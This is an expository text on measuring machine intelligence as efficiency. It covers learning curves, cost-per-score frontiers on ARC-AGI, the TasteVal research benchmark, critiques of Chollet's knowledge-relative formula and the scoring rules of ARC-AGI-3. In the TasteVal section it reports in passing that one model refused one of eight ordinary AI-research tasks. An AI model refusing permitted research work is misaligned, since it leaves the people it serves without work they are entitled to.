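Testers seldom count harm, although a learner driver who needs ten crashes is worse than one who needs none, regardless of how many lessons each takes. Counting harm shows whether an agent foresees danger. But it also gives a good score to an agent that never attempts anything, and a short test can miss rare disasters. If each trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, an agent will get through 100 trials without one about 90 per cent of the time. Dividing by harm would then give it infinite efficiency. A tester can avoid that by setting a limit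 on harm and comparing only the agents that stay within it.

The simplest way to keep uncounted resources from distorting a measure of efficiency is to hold them fixed. The ARC Prize competition, for instance, gives each entry a computing budget of $50 and no internet access. When a tester can't fix a resource, for example because a person can't run on the same chip as a program, the next best option is to record how much of it each one used.

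### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the amount of a resource it has used so far. Suppose two agents, A and B, are learning to sort parts in a factory, and the resource is practice trials. A's score rises from zero to 80 per cent in 50 trials, reaches 85 per cent after 100, and then stops improving. B takes 200 trials to reach 80 per cent but reaches 99 per cent after 400. To keep the arithmetic simple, both curves consist of straight lines.

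Testers usually turn such curves into a number by counting the trials each agent needs to reach a threshold. At a threshold of 80 per cent, A needs 50 and B needs 200, so A is four times as efficient. At 90 per cent, B needs about 305 and A never reaches it. A tester can therefore determine which agent looks more efficient by choosing the threshold. Real curves are also jagged, so a lucky streak can push an agent over the threshold early. Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold for, say, 50 trials in a row reduces this risk.

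The area under the curve uses every point, so it doesn't need a threshold. Dividing the area by the number of trials gives the agent's average score across all trials. The table compares this average with the agent's final score.

| Trials allowed | Final score of A | Final score of B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 40 | 61 | 20 |
| 200 | 85 | 80 | 73 | 40 |
| 400 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 65 |
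| 1,000 | 85 | 99 | 83 | 85 |

B overtakes A in final score after about 253 trials, but in average score only after about 809. If the test ends between those two points, the two scores rank the agents differently. Neither ranking is wrong, because the scores suit different uses. If the factory has to use the parts that the agents sort while learning, early mistakes matter and the average is the right measure. If mistakes during practice do no harm, only the final score matters. The tester should set the number of trials to match the intended use, or else publish the whole curve.

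Prior knowledge can look like fast learning on all these measures. An agent that starts at 78 per cent may reach 80 after five trials, having learned almost nothing. Subtracting the starting score helps only a little, because the remaining points are probably the hardest to gain. Knowledge can also make the learning curve steeper without raising the starting score, for example if the agent has sorted similar parts before and only needs to find out which bin is which.

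Researchers who test robots that find their way through buildings often use success weighted by path length. For N attempts the formula is

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S × L / max(P, L),

where S is 1 if the robot reaches its destination and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest route and P is the length of the route it took. If the shortest route is 20 metres and the robot walks 25, it gets 0.8 for that attempt. A robot that always arrives but walks 40 metres each time scores 0.5. Another that takes the perfect route in six attempts out of ten and gets lost in the other four scores 0.6, so it ranks higher, which is hard to accept if the robot is delivering medicine.

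The shortest route is also an unfair standard for a robot that has never seen the building, because it has to look for the destination first. A robot with the floor plan in memory can score a perfect 1 without exploring. Comparing robots with people who are new to the building is fairer, since exploring then lengthens the routes of both.

### Dividing achievement by resources

Several definitions of intelligence include efficiency. Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's achievements. He added an "efficient" version that keeps the same weights but divides each achievement V by the computing effort Q the agent used for it, so each term becomes ν × γ × τ × V/Q.

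Because success is divided by effort separately for each goal, successes that take little effort dominate the total. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, one easy and one hard. Agent C solves the easy one with one unit of effort, spends one unit on the hard one and gives up. Its score is 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 0/1 = 0.5. Agent D spends two units on the easy task, because it checks its answer, and solves the hard one with 100 units. Its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/100, or about 0.26. By this measure, C is nearly twice as intelligent as D, whose solution to the hard task adds only 0.005 to its score.

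In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used. Optimization power is higher when a smaller share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If a delivery firm has 1,024 possible schedules and an agent finds the best, the share is 1/1,024, which gives 10 bits. Finding the fourth best gives 8 bits. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, adopts the idea as a working definition. It argues that if two agents are equally able to get what they want but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be doing it more intelligently.

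The economist Robin Hanson objected in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's post that simple division makes little sense. He thought the measure needs a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs, and therefore also gives marginal returns, meaning how much output another unit of each input would add. If one agent finds a top-four schedule in one minute and another finds the best schedule in five, the first gets 8 bits per minute and the second gets 2. But a manager who has five minutes to spare needs to know whether the first agent would also find the best schedule if given four more minutes, and can't tell that from the ratio.

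Yudkowsky replied that economists can take products and prices for granted, whereas an intelligent system may find a way to its goal that makes the intermediate products unnecessary. That is a fair worry about how to value output, but it applies equally to the ratio. Hanson's point about the shape of the curve still holds. For example, after 100 trials, more practice does not help A but helps B a great deal.

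### Fast and slow agents

Time is also hard to account for, because agents differ so much in speed. Legg and Hutter's measure counts rounds, so an agent could think for a century between moves without lowering its score. If the tester instead sets a time limit and adds up rewards, a fast and mediocre agent can beat a slow and careful one by making more moves. Averaging over moves removes that advantage but lets an agent raise its score by choosing when to stop. An agent that guesses at random, winning or losing a point each time, can stop once it is one point ahead, so in a long session it will nearly always finish with a positive average.

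Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to build a test for agents of any speed or ability. It starts with very simple environments and short sessions. The environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, and the sessions grow longer as the test goes on. They call it an anytime test because a tester can stop it at any time and get an approximate score, which improves the longer the test runs. This spares a slow agent from being judged on one short session. Duration still matters, so the score should be reported with the length of the test, since a program may make a million moves in an hour and a very slow agent only three.

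Other researchers build thinking time into the measure itself. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) outlines a practical version of Legg and Hutter's definition that takes computation time into account. In *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (2013), the environment can change at any step of the agent's own computation. How much slow thinking lowers an agent's score then depends on the environment. It makes no difference in a game of chess by post, but an agent that thinks too slowly will fail to catch a ball. The tester doesn't have to choose a divisor but still has to choose the environments, and a test with many that change quickly will favour quick agents.

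### One number or a frontier

Systems that do about equally well on the same test can differ enormously in cost. The table shows ARC-AGI-1 results from Vahdati and colleagues, as of February 2026, with the ratio added. Pang's system is a language model that builds a library of small programs and reuses them.

| System | Score (per cent) | Cost per puzzle | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7 | $0.17 | 498 |
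| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | $1.88 | 49 |
| Pang's library | 77.1 | $3.97 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0 | $7.17 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5 | $11.64 | 8 |
| o3, expensive run | 87.5 | $4,500 | 0.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash and o3 score less than three points apart, but o3 cost about 26,000 times as much. The survey also says that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as a person, whose one or two minutes of work it values at $0.30 to $0.60. This contradicts its own table, in which Flash is cheaper than a person and scores higher than the average individual, who solves about 76 per cent.

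Points per dollar is a poor way to rank these systems. It puts Pang's library above Deep Think, although nobody would have a reason to choose Pang's library when Flash costs less and scores higher. A frontier avoids this problem by including only systems for which no other system costs less and scores at least as high. Here it includes Flash, Opus 4.6 and Deep Think, and excludes the other three.

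Choosing among the systems on the frontier depends on how much a solved puzzle is worth. Going from Flash to Opus 4.6 costs $1.71 more per puzzle and raises the chance of a solution by 8.3 points, which pays off if a solution is worth more than about $21. Going from Opus 4.6 to Deep Think pays off if a solution is worth more than about $176. These are Hanson's marginal returns, and they fall steeply. o3's expensive run cost about 175 times as much as its cheap one and scored 12 points higher.

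Fewer parallel attempts can't fully explain the 390-fold fall in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, though Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of it to them rather than to better reasoning. By their figures, o3 with only six attempts scored 75.7 per cent at $26 a puzzle, so GPT-5.2 Pro did 15 points better for less than half the price. None of these costs includes training, so we can't tell from them whether better reasoning or more practice with similar puzzles made the difference. A developer who spends millions preparing a model can make it look very efficient per puzzle. Dividing the training cost by the number of uses would be fair to a buyer, but the model would then seem more intelligent the more it was used.

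### Efficiency at research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured efficiency on work that takes experts days. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a small language model. The test-taker only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI model, the same for everybody, writes the code and runs it on a single powerful chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

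To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and find when the stronger one first reached it. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert ends with after 40, the model is twice as efficient. This avoids the problem with agents C and D, because it never compares a failure that used few resources with a success that used many. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it typically matched their final result after about 17 hours. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied between tasks. The model also refused one of the eight tasks.

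Its final scores were only 1.14 times the experts'. The two figures are consistent if progress is slow late in an attempt, because a small gain in score then takes many hours of work. The apparent rate of progress also depends heavily on the unit. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period studied.

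Unlike the comparison between A and B, this ranking depends little on the budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt short, at any point from 10 hours onwards, Opus 5.5 remained 2.0 to 2.4 times as efficient, and the order of the models hardly changed.

But the measure counts only the chip time used for experiments, and a model can do unlimited reasoning between them. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, rose from 0.58 times the human standard at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Part of the efficiency per hour of chip time therefore comes from reasoning that the measure leaves out. Measuring by cost still favors the model, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a human attempt cost $9,123. Most of the human cost is salary at $119 an hour, so equally good researchers on lower wages would narrow the gap.

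It is harder to say how much of the result is ability and how much is stored research knowledge. The models can't have memorised solutions to the tasks, since none exist online, but they could have memorised the methods. A researcher who already knows which techniques usually work can skip the experiments that would have shown this, and so saves chip time without reasoning any better. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found many combinations of known techniques and some modified ones, but no submission with an invented component. This is consistent with the view that the models draw mainly on what they have read, but the same could be said of the experts, since 72 per cent of their submissions were combinations, 8 per cent were modifications and none were inventions.

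Some of the evidence points to learning during the attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its result after 30 of the 40 hours in 43 per cent of its attempts, compared with 21 per cent for the older GPT-5. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. Feedback would help a model less if it were only applying known recipes. But hiding the scoring method also made the goal less clear, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

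The tasks also give every test-taker the problem, so they don't test the ability to find a good one, which may be a separate skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), models that had read the literature up to 2025 proposed research that resembled the next year's publications far less than human communities' ideas did. Resemblance is an imperfect measure of quality, because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss.

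Jaffe and Sherburn want to forecast how fast AI research will go, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a model saves an experiment by reasoning or by remembering. A measure of intelligence relative to knowledge has to distinguish the two. One could do so by repeating the comparison in an invented field, such as a simulated chemistry with made-up laws, where the published literature wouldn't help anyone. If Opus 5.5 were still 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts there, what it had read would be very unlikely to explain the advantage.

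## Combining knowledge, experience and difficulty in one score

A tester may have figures for each agent's skill, prior knowledge and experience, and still not know whether to rank the agent that knew more above the one that practised more. Chollet published a formula for this in 2019, based on his view that knowledge an agent starts with should lower its score. With the subscripts left out, it is:

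I = average over T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

T ranges over the scope, the set of tasks the score is meant to cover. C ranges over the curricula, or courses of practice, that bring the agent to the required skill θ. GD is the generalization difficulty, P is the agent's priors (its built-in knowledge) and E is its experience. An agent therefore scores higher for reaching a skill that its practice didn't prepare it for, and lower if it already knew a lot or was shown a lot.

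### The terms

Chollet measures GD, P and E against the same program S, the shortest that reaches the required skill. K(S) is the description length of S, and K(S | X) is the number of bits a program still needs to produce S when it can consult X. In the puzzle with merging and splitting blocks, K(S) was 500 bits.

Suppose the practice puzzles show blocks merging but never splitting. R, the shortest program that solves every practice puzzle, then covers only merging, and turning it into a program that works in the test takes another 250 bits. The generalization difficulty is GD = K(S | R) / K(S), or 250/500 = 0.5. It would be zero if practice covered everything in the test, and close to 1 if practice had almost nothing to do with the test.

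Priors are the share of S that the agent's starting state supplies: P = [K(S) − K(S | start)] / K(S). The ten-line hint that left 50 bits to work out gives P = 0.9, and the encyclopedia that didn't help gives P = 0.

Experience, E, measures the relevant information that the agent receives during practice. Each step contributes K(S | state) − K(S | state, data), the drop in the bits still needed for S when the new data are added to what the agent already has. E is the sum of these drops divided by K(S). Irrelevant data and facts the agent has already stored don't raise E, but a fact that the agent forgets and receives again counts twice.

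The same agent might get a helpful or an unhelpful set of practice puzzles, so each curriculum has a probability, p(C). The sum includes only curricula after which the agent reaches the required skill. If those have a total probability of 0.7, the other 0.3 adds nothing, which favours agents that learn reliably.

The weight ω puts skills on a common scale, since one game may be scored in points and another as a percentage. It also lets the tester count important tasks more heavily. The formula then averages the results over all the tasks in the scope. Chollet also gives a second version, which replaces the fixed θ with the highest skill the agent can reach.

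### Two agents on one task

With one task, one curriculum and all the weights set to 1, the score for an agent that reaches the required skill is GD / (P + E). Suppose the difficulty (GD) is 0.5. Agent A has priors (P) of 0.8 and experience (E) of 0.1, so it scores 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Agent B has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Both end up equally skilled, but A already knew 400 of the 500 bits and B only 50.

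A's score is impossible under Chollet's full definitions. The difficulty in his final formula is K(S | R, start) / K(S), which also takes the agent's starting knowledge into account so that an agent gets no credit for novelty its makers prepared it for. A was missing only 100 bits at the start, so its difficulty is at most 0.2, and its score is at most 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

Prior knowledge therefore counts against an agent twice, by increasing the divisor and by limiting the difficulty. With experience fixed at 0.1, raising priors from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the highest possible score from 4.5 to 0.22, a factor of about 20. The larger divisor alone would lower it by a factor of 4.5. A tester who wants to count knowledge only once could use the simpler definition of difficulty, which depends on the task and the practice but not on the agent.

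B can score 1.25 only if it found a program that is longer than the shortest solution but does as well. B's knowledge and practice supplied 200 of the 500 bits. If B had worked out the shortest solution from them without guessing, they would have contained all the information in it, so P + E would be at least 1 and B's score at most 0.5.

Even that is impossible for many puzzles. Suppose a puzzle has a limited number of situations, each with exactly one right answer, and the required skill is a perfect score. A short search program, given the length of the shortest solution, could try every program of that length until one matched all of B's answers. B's longer program would therefore contain nearly all the information in the shortest one, and P + E would again be close to 1 or higher. On such tasks, no agent that succeeds without guessing can score much higher than the task's difficulty.

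### What is wrong with the formula

The best-known objection is that nobody can calculate description length. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that the ratios in the formula depend heavily on the programming language. If the shortest descriptions are 1 bit and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that makes every description a million bits longer, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

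A tester can avoid this extreme by fixing a simple language with little built in. But solutions to small puzzles are so short that even modest differences between languages matter. If another language adds 500 bits to both figures for the block puzzle, the puzzle's difficulty rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Gurevich also proves that no program can estimate description length to within a fixed margin. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* suggests approximating it instead, for example by limiting computing time. These approximations give upper limits on the lengths, but the ratio of two upper limits can be higher or lower than the true ratio. A tester might estimate that a solution takes 500 bits to describe without the agent's knowledge and 400 with it, and report priors of 0.2. If the true lengths are 450 and 90, the priors are 0.8.

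This is a defect of the formula rather than the idea. Gurevich points out that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and thinks description length can serve as inspiration without being taken literally. That seems right, because a tester can measure relevant knowledge in other units, such as the number of practice examples the knowledge replaces.

Chollet acknowledges that the formula also leaves out computation, and he lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. Vahdati and colleagues say that the thousandfold differences in cost between equally accurate ARC systems support his framework, but cost isn't a term in his formula.

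Adding a term for the resources an agent uses wouldn't fully solve the problem, because description length doesn't measure how hard it is to work something out. Suppose three examples are enough to determine a rule. One agent works out the rule after three examples, while another stores every example and works it out after 3,000. The second agent had all the information it needed in memory after the third example, so by Chollet's definition the other 2,997 gave it no further experience. If both agents start with the same knowledge and get the same 3,000 examples, they get the same score, although almost anyone would call the first a far more efficient learner. This is a serious defect in a measure of learning efficiency, and counting the examples each agent needed would avoid it.

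Adding P and E treats a bit known beforehand as equal to a bit learned in practice. This makes sense because either one leaves the agent with one bit less of the same solution to work out. Statisticians do something similar when they add the length of each explanation to the length of the data it leaves unexplained and choose the explanation with the smallest total.

But the two kinds of information may not be equally hard to supply, and the exchange rate between them can decide the ranking. Suppose agent C has priors of 0.6 and experience of 0.1, agent D has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.5, and both face a difficulty of 0.4. If a bit of each counts the same, D ranks first. If a bit of experience counts more than 1.25 times as much as a bit of prior knowledge, C ranks first. The tester can publish the rate at which the order changes.

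An agent with almost no priors can also get an extreme score, but only if it needs almost no experience either. If difficulty is 0.5 and priors and experience are each 0.01, the score is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. An agent would most likely get this score through a lucky guess, which a tester can correct for by repeating the test. If the guess succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average score is 0.025. Measurement error is harder to correct, because misjudging such a small divisor by 0.02 can halve or double the score.

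CompressARC, the small program that trains on one puzzle at a time, is a real system with few priors. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains that it treats each puzzle as something to compress, on the theory that the best possible compressor would also be the best predictor. It is unlikely to get an extreme score, because ARC puzzles have one right answer, so nearly all the information in its solutions must have come from its code or the examples, except where it guessed. It also gets no credit for the 80 per cent of puzzles it fails.

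### What a better formula wouldn't fix

Even if the formula works well, someone has to choose the scope and the weights. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition based on skill acquisition may be so tied to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles. The formula allows any scope, so this criticism applies mainly to the ARC tests.

Chen argues that learning efficiency doesn't match what people mean by intelligence. Studies find that children learn better than adults, so by this measure human intelligence would decline with age. Learning curves can also cross, as they did for the two agents sorting parts, so the ranking can depend on the level of skill required. Chen is right that both problems come from defining intelligence as learning efficiency, but wrong to say that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing resources, since Chollet's formula lowers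 the score for every relevant bit of data.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who has proposed a definition of "educability", told Gurevich that he doubts that any model corresponds well to what people mean by "intelligence". He thinks anyone proposing a model has to show which important phenomenon it captures. Chollet's idea can meet that requirement if it is presented as a measure of learning from limited information, but it is harder to defend as a measure of everything people call intelligence.

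### Attempts to calculate it

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) turned Chollet's framework into a computable score, the g-index. A language model reads an instruction in English, such as a request to search Google and save the results, and writes a program as a diagram of connected steps. Its skill is how closely the diagram matches a reference solution. The difficulty depends on the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between that solution and the most similar program in the training set. A plain Google search and a search that also saves the results to a file are about 0.3 apart, while scheduling a job and playing a YouTube video are 0.96 apart.

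They trained four language models further on these tasks. The smallest, with 345 million parameters, got the highest g-index (7,903), with a match of 0.697. A model with 1.5 billion parameters matched slightly better, at 0.708, but its g-index was only 6,390 because it used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computation.

The g-index does not measure prior knowledge, which is the most important part of a knowledge-relative measure. All four models had already learned from large amounts of text, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues treated the models' priors as a negligible constant and counted only the computation used for further training as experience. They concede that they don't know how to compare such a model fairly with one trained from scratch. They also ask whether human priors should be infinite because people have had thousands of years to build them, but that would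 give every person a g-index of zero.

Another weakness is that the constants in the formula were set according to trends in the experiments. An improvement of 0.01 in the match raises the score by about 6 per cent. For the smallest model, doubling the computation would lower the score by only 3 or 4 per cent, so a tiny gain in skill can outweigh a doubling of the computation. The tests also required little generalization, since their average distance from the training tasks was 0.09.

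In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to calculate only the difficulty of a task. They start with a vast set of mathematical functions, consider those that fit the training data, and estimate what share of these also work on new data. If the share is one in 1,024, the task needs 10 bits of assumptions from the designer. By this method, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, needs about 10^41 bits. Omniglot, a test of recognising handwritten characters from a single example each, needs about 10^145 bits.

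No model could store nearly that much information. On ImageNet, even a simple linear model gets credit for 2.06 × 10^41 bits, compared with 2.46 × 10^41 for the best neural network in the comparison. The figures are so large because they measure how much of the starting set an assumption excludes. Stating that a relationship is linear takes only a few words but rules out nearly all functions. The method therefore doesn't estimate description length, though it does rank some familiar tasks in the expected order. Boopathy and colleagues say they aimed to capture general trends, not precise values.

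In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) let the tester choose the starting set of models. They train many models from this set and use the distribution of their errors to estimate how rarely a model would be good enough. A photograph task needs fewer bits if the set contains only networks whose structure suits images than if it contains every kind of neural network. The result therefore depends on the starting set, much as description length depends on the programming language.

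*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) presents itself as putting Chollet's framework into practice. It uses generated ARC examples to supply the priors, classifies the tasks to study their difficulty, and trains the network further to measure efficiency. This can show how a network learns after a given preparation, but supplying knowledge doesn't show how much of each solution that knowledge already contains.

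The terms are easiest to calculate in an artificial world where the tester wrote all the rules. Gangloff and Hůla point out that Legg and Hutter's definition did not include a practical set of tasks of known difficulty, and they offer their Sudoku-like worlds as such a set.

A tester could use these worlds to calculate priors in bits. If a world can have any three extra rules from the pool of 49, there are 18,424 possible combinations, and an agent that knows the pool needs 14.2 bits to identify the right one. If the agent already knows one of the three rules, 1,128 combinations remain and it needs only 10.1 bits, so its priors are about 0.28. The calculation is exact, but it applies only to agents that know the pool, and it doesn't count their knowledge of the pool as part of their priors.

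### Replacing the formula

One newer proposal, Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the system's total description length. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its score is log2(100)/700, or about 0.01. The score falls as the table grows. A program that can multiply numbers of any length stays the same size while its possible outputs increase without limit, so its score rises. Choi uses this difference to distinguish knowing from memorising.

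The measure rightly gives Block's giant table of conversations a tiny score, about 10^−400 for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. But it lowers a system's score for everything the system stores, relevant or not, so the machine with the encyclopedia would score lower because of the chemistry it stores. The measure also has no term for experience, so two agents that end up with the same program get the same score even if one needed three lessons and the other a million. And a multiplication program that an engineer wrote gets full credit, although Chollet would attribute the intelligence to the engineer.

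*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures how well a whole agent system compresses information. Earlier research, which measured language models on their own, found that those that compress text better also tend to do better on other tests. Measuring the whole system makes sense when the harness contributes much of the skill, though good compression can still rest on knowledge from training.

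*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This accounts for computation, which Chollet left out. Chen prefers a definition that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the prediction, because two people may both expect rain while only one takes an umbrella. Neither definition has a term for what the agent knew before the test, which is the part of Chollet's formula that matters most here.

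### What practical tests keep

Practical tests control prior knowledge and limit experience instead of measuring them. Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify priors fully, and the score on his original ARC test is the share of tasks solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* still quotes his definition in words and names prior knowledge and experience as the two resources an agent can use. It controls prior knowledge by restricting the tasks to core knowledge.

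If every agent started with the same relevant knowledge and learned from the same examples, P, E and GD would be about the same for all of them. The formula would then rank agents by skill alone, and the share of tasks solved would put them in the same order, though it wouldn't be a value of the formula. If one agent has practised on similar puzzles, its priors are higher and its score should be lower, but the share of tasks solved doesn't account for this.

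The limit on experience has also weakened. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle typically has three to five examples, partly because people made them all by hand over several months. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a program that produces new examples for all 400 public training puzzles. A programming contest used it to generate 100,000 examples so that entrants couldn't win by storing the answers. Developers can use such a program to give a model far more practice on a public puzzle than the original examples allowed. Secret puzzles are safer, because someone has to know a puzzle's rule to write a generator for it.

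A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent has learned the whole rule. *PotARCin* (2026) treats the examples as the experience and the rule as the skill, and tests whether a model can reuse the rule in closely related applications. This is closer to Chollet's definition than checking a single output grid, because the definition requires a program that works across a task's situations.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) gives agents a stream of ARC tasks over 200 rounds, then checks whether they still have a skill when a similar task comes up and whether it helps them with related tasks they haven't seen. Chollet's formula is poorly suited to this kind of test because it could lower an agent's score for remembering, as happened to the agent tested on Monday and again on Friday. To use it, a tester would have to measure priors once, at the start of the stream, and count everything after that as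 experience.

ARC-AGI-3 also records how many actions an agent takes, which is closer to measuring experience than giving every agent the same few examples. But an agent may learn a lot about a game from one action and nothing from another, so the number of actions isn't a value of E. The test still doesn't estimate P.

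## A full measurement worked through: ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model it tested scored 0.5 per cent. In September another model scored 99.9 per cent. The Foundation built the test on Chollet's view of general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It tried to give every test-taker the same starting knowledge, measured efficiency in actions and combined the results into one score. The meaning of the 99.9 per cent score depends on how the Foundation did each of these things.

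### The games

The test has 135 new turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An AI model receives each screen as text, with a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and its goal is to win.

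Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and lets the player find out how the game works, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only core knowledge. To rule out lucky wins, they also required that a program playing at random for up to a million moves fail to win any level after the first. First levels can be easier to win by chance. In one game, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

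The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which have a small risk of leaking because the models run on their developers' servers. It uses the last 55, which are fully private, for the annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the Foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game, so a typical person might still fail many of them.

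The participants also tried about nine games each in a 90-minute session. The Foundation likens its official AI runs to a person walking into the test centre for the first time, but most human attempts came from people who had already played other games that day. Models don't get this practice, because the standard harness doesn't carry their notes from one game to the next.

### Turning actions into a score

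The score compares an agent's actions with a human count, level by level. If people need h actions and the agent takes a, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

or zero if the agent doesn't complete the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and using tools are free. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on. The final score is the plain average over all games.

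Suppose an agent plays a five-level game. It matches the human action count on levels 1 and 2, doubles it on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5.

| Level | h/a | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4.75 |

Its score is 4.75/15, or about 32 per cent, even though it completed four of the five levels.

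The squaring accounts for part of the gap. Without it, the agent would get half credit on levels 3 and 4 and score 43 per cent. The Foundation thought that was too generous for taking twice as many actions, and wanted to separate agents near human efficiency more clearly from those well below it. The weights also lower the score, which would be 50 per cent if all levels counted equally. Later levels count more because an agent may complete the first one by chance, while the last usually requires understanding the whole game.

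The limit of 1.15 in the formula stops a single shortcut from dominating the score. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes two, it doesn't get ten times the human score. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. Without it, an agent that finished only the first three levels, in half as many actions as people, would score 53 per cent. The cap reduces this to 6/15, or 40 per cent.

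The formula assumes five levels, although the games have at least six. With six levels the weights add up to 21, so the agent in the table would score only 23 per cent if it got no further.

To save money, the Foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes five times as many actions earns only 4 per cent. But the cut-off may also keep the model from reaching later levels. Suppose a model needs 300 actions to understand level 1, where people need 50, and then matches people on the other four levels. Without the cut-off, it would score about 94 per cent. With the cut-off, it would score zero if being stopped ends the game, as the Foundation's wording suggests.

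### Which cap, and which human?

The paper gives two different maximums for a level score. The formula applies the cap before squaring, so the highest level score is 1.15², or 132 per cent, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. Because the score for the whole game can't exceed 100 per cent, the difference matters only when speed on some levels makes up for slowness on others. Under the formula, an agent that uses half as many actions as people on levels 1 to 4 can take two-thirds more than people on level 5 and still score 100 per cent. Under the 115 per cent maximum, it could take only about a fifth more. Either way, an agent can get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level.

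The human count h also has two definitions. In the paper it is the "upper-median" of the people who completed the level, for example the third-fastest of four or five. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, it is the median. These are the same for five people, but for four the usual median is halfway between the second and the third. If four people took 20, 24, 40 and 60 actions, the upper-median is 40 and the usual median is 32, so an agent that took 40 actions would score 100 per cent with the first and 64 per cent with the second. The gap shrinks when more people finish or their counts are close together, and the September wording may just be shorthand for the upper-median.

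Both definitions exclude people who didn't finish a level from that level's baseline. If only three of ten people complete the last level, the agent has to match the middle one of those three. A score of 100 per cent therefore represents a typical successful player rather than an average player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the Foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

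### From half a per cent to 100

A small neural network won a trial competition in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It learned which actions change the screen and used this to guide its search. The four general AI models that the Foundation tested on the full release in March 2026 did far worse, scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the Foundation then analysed 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both still scored below 1 per cent, and the same three kinds of error recurred across the runs.

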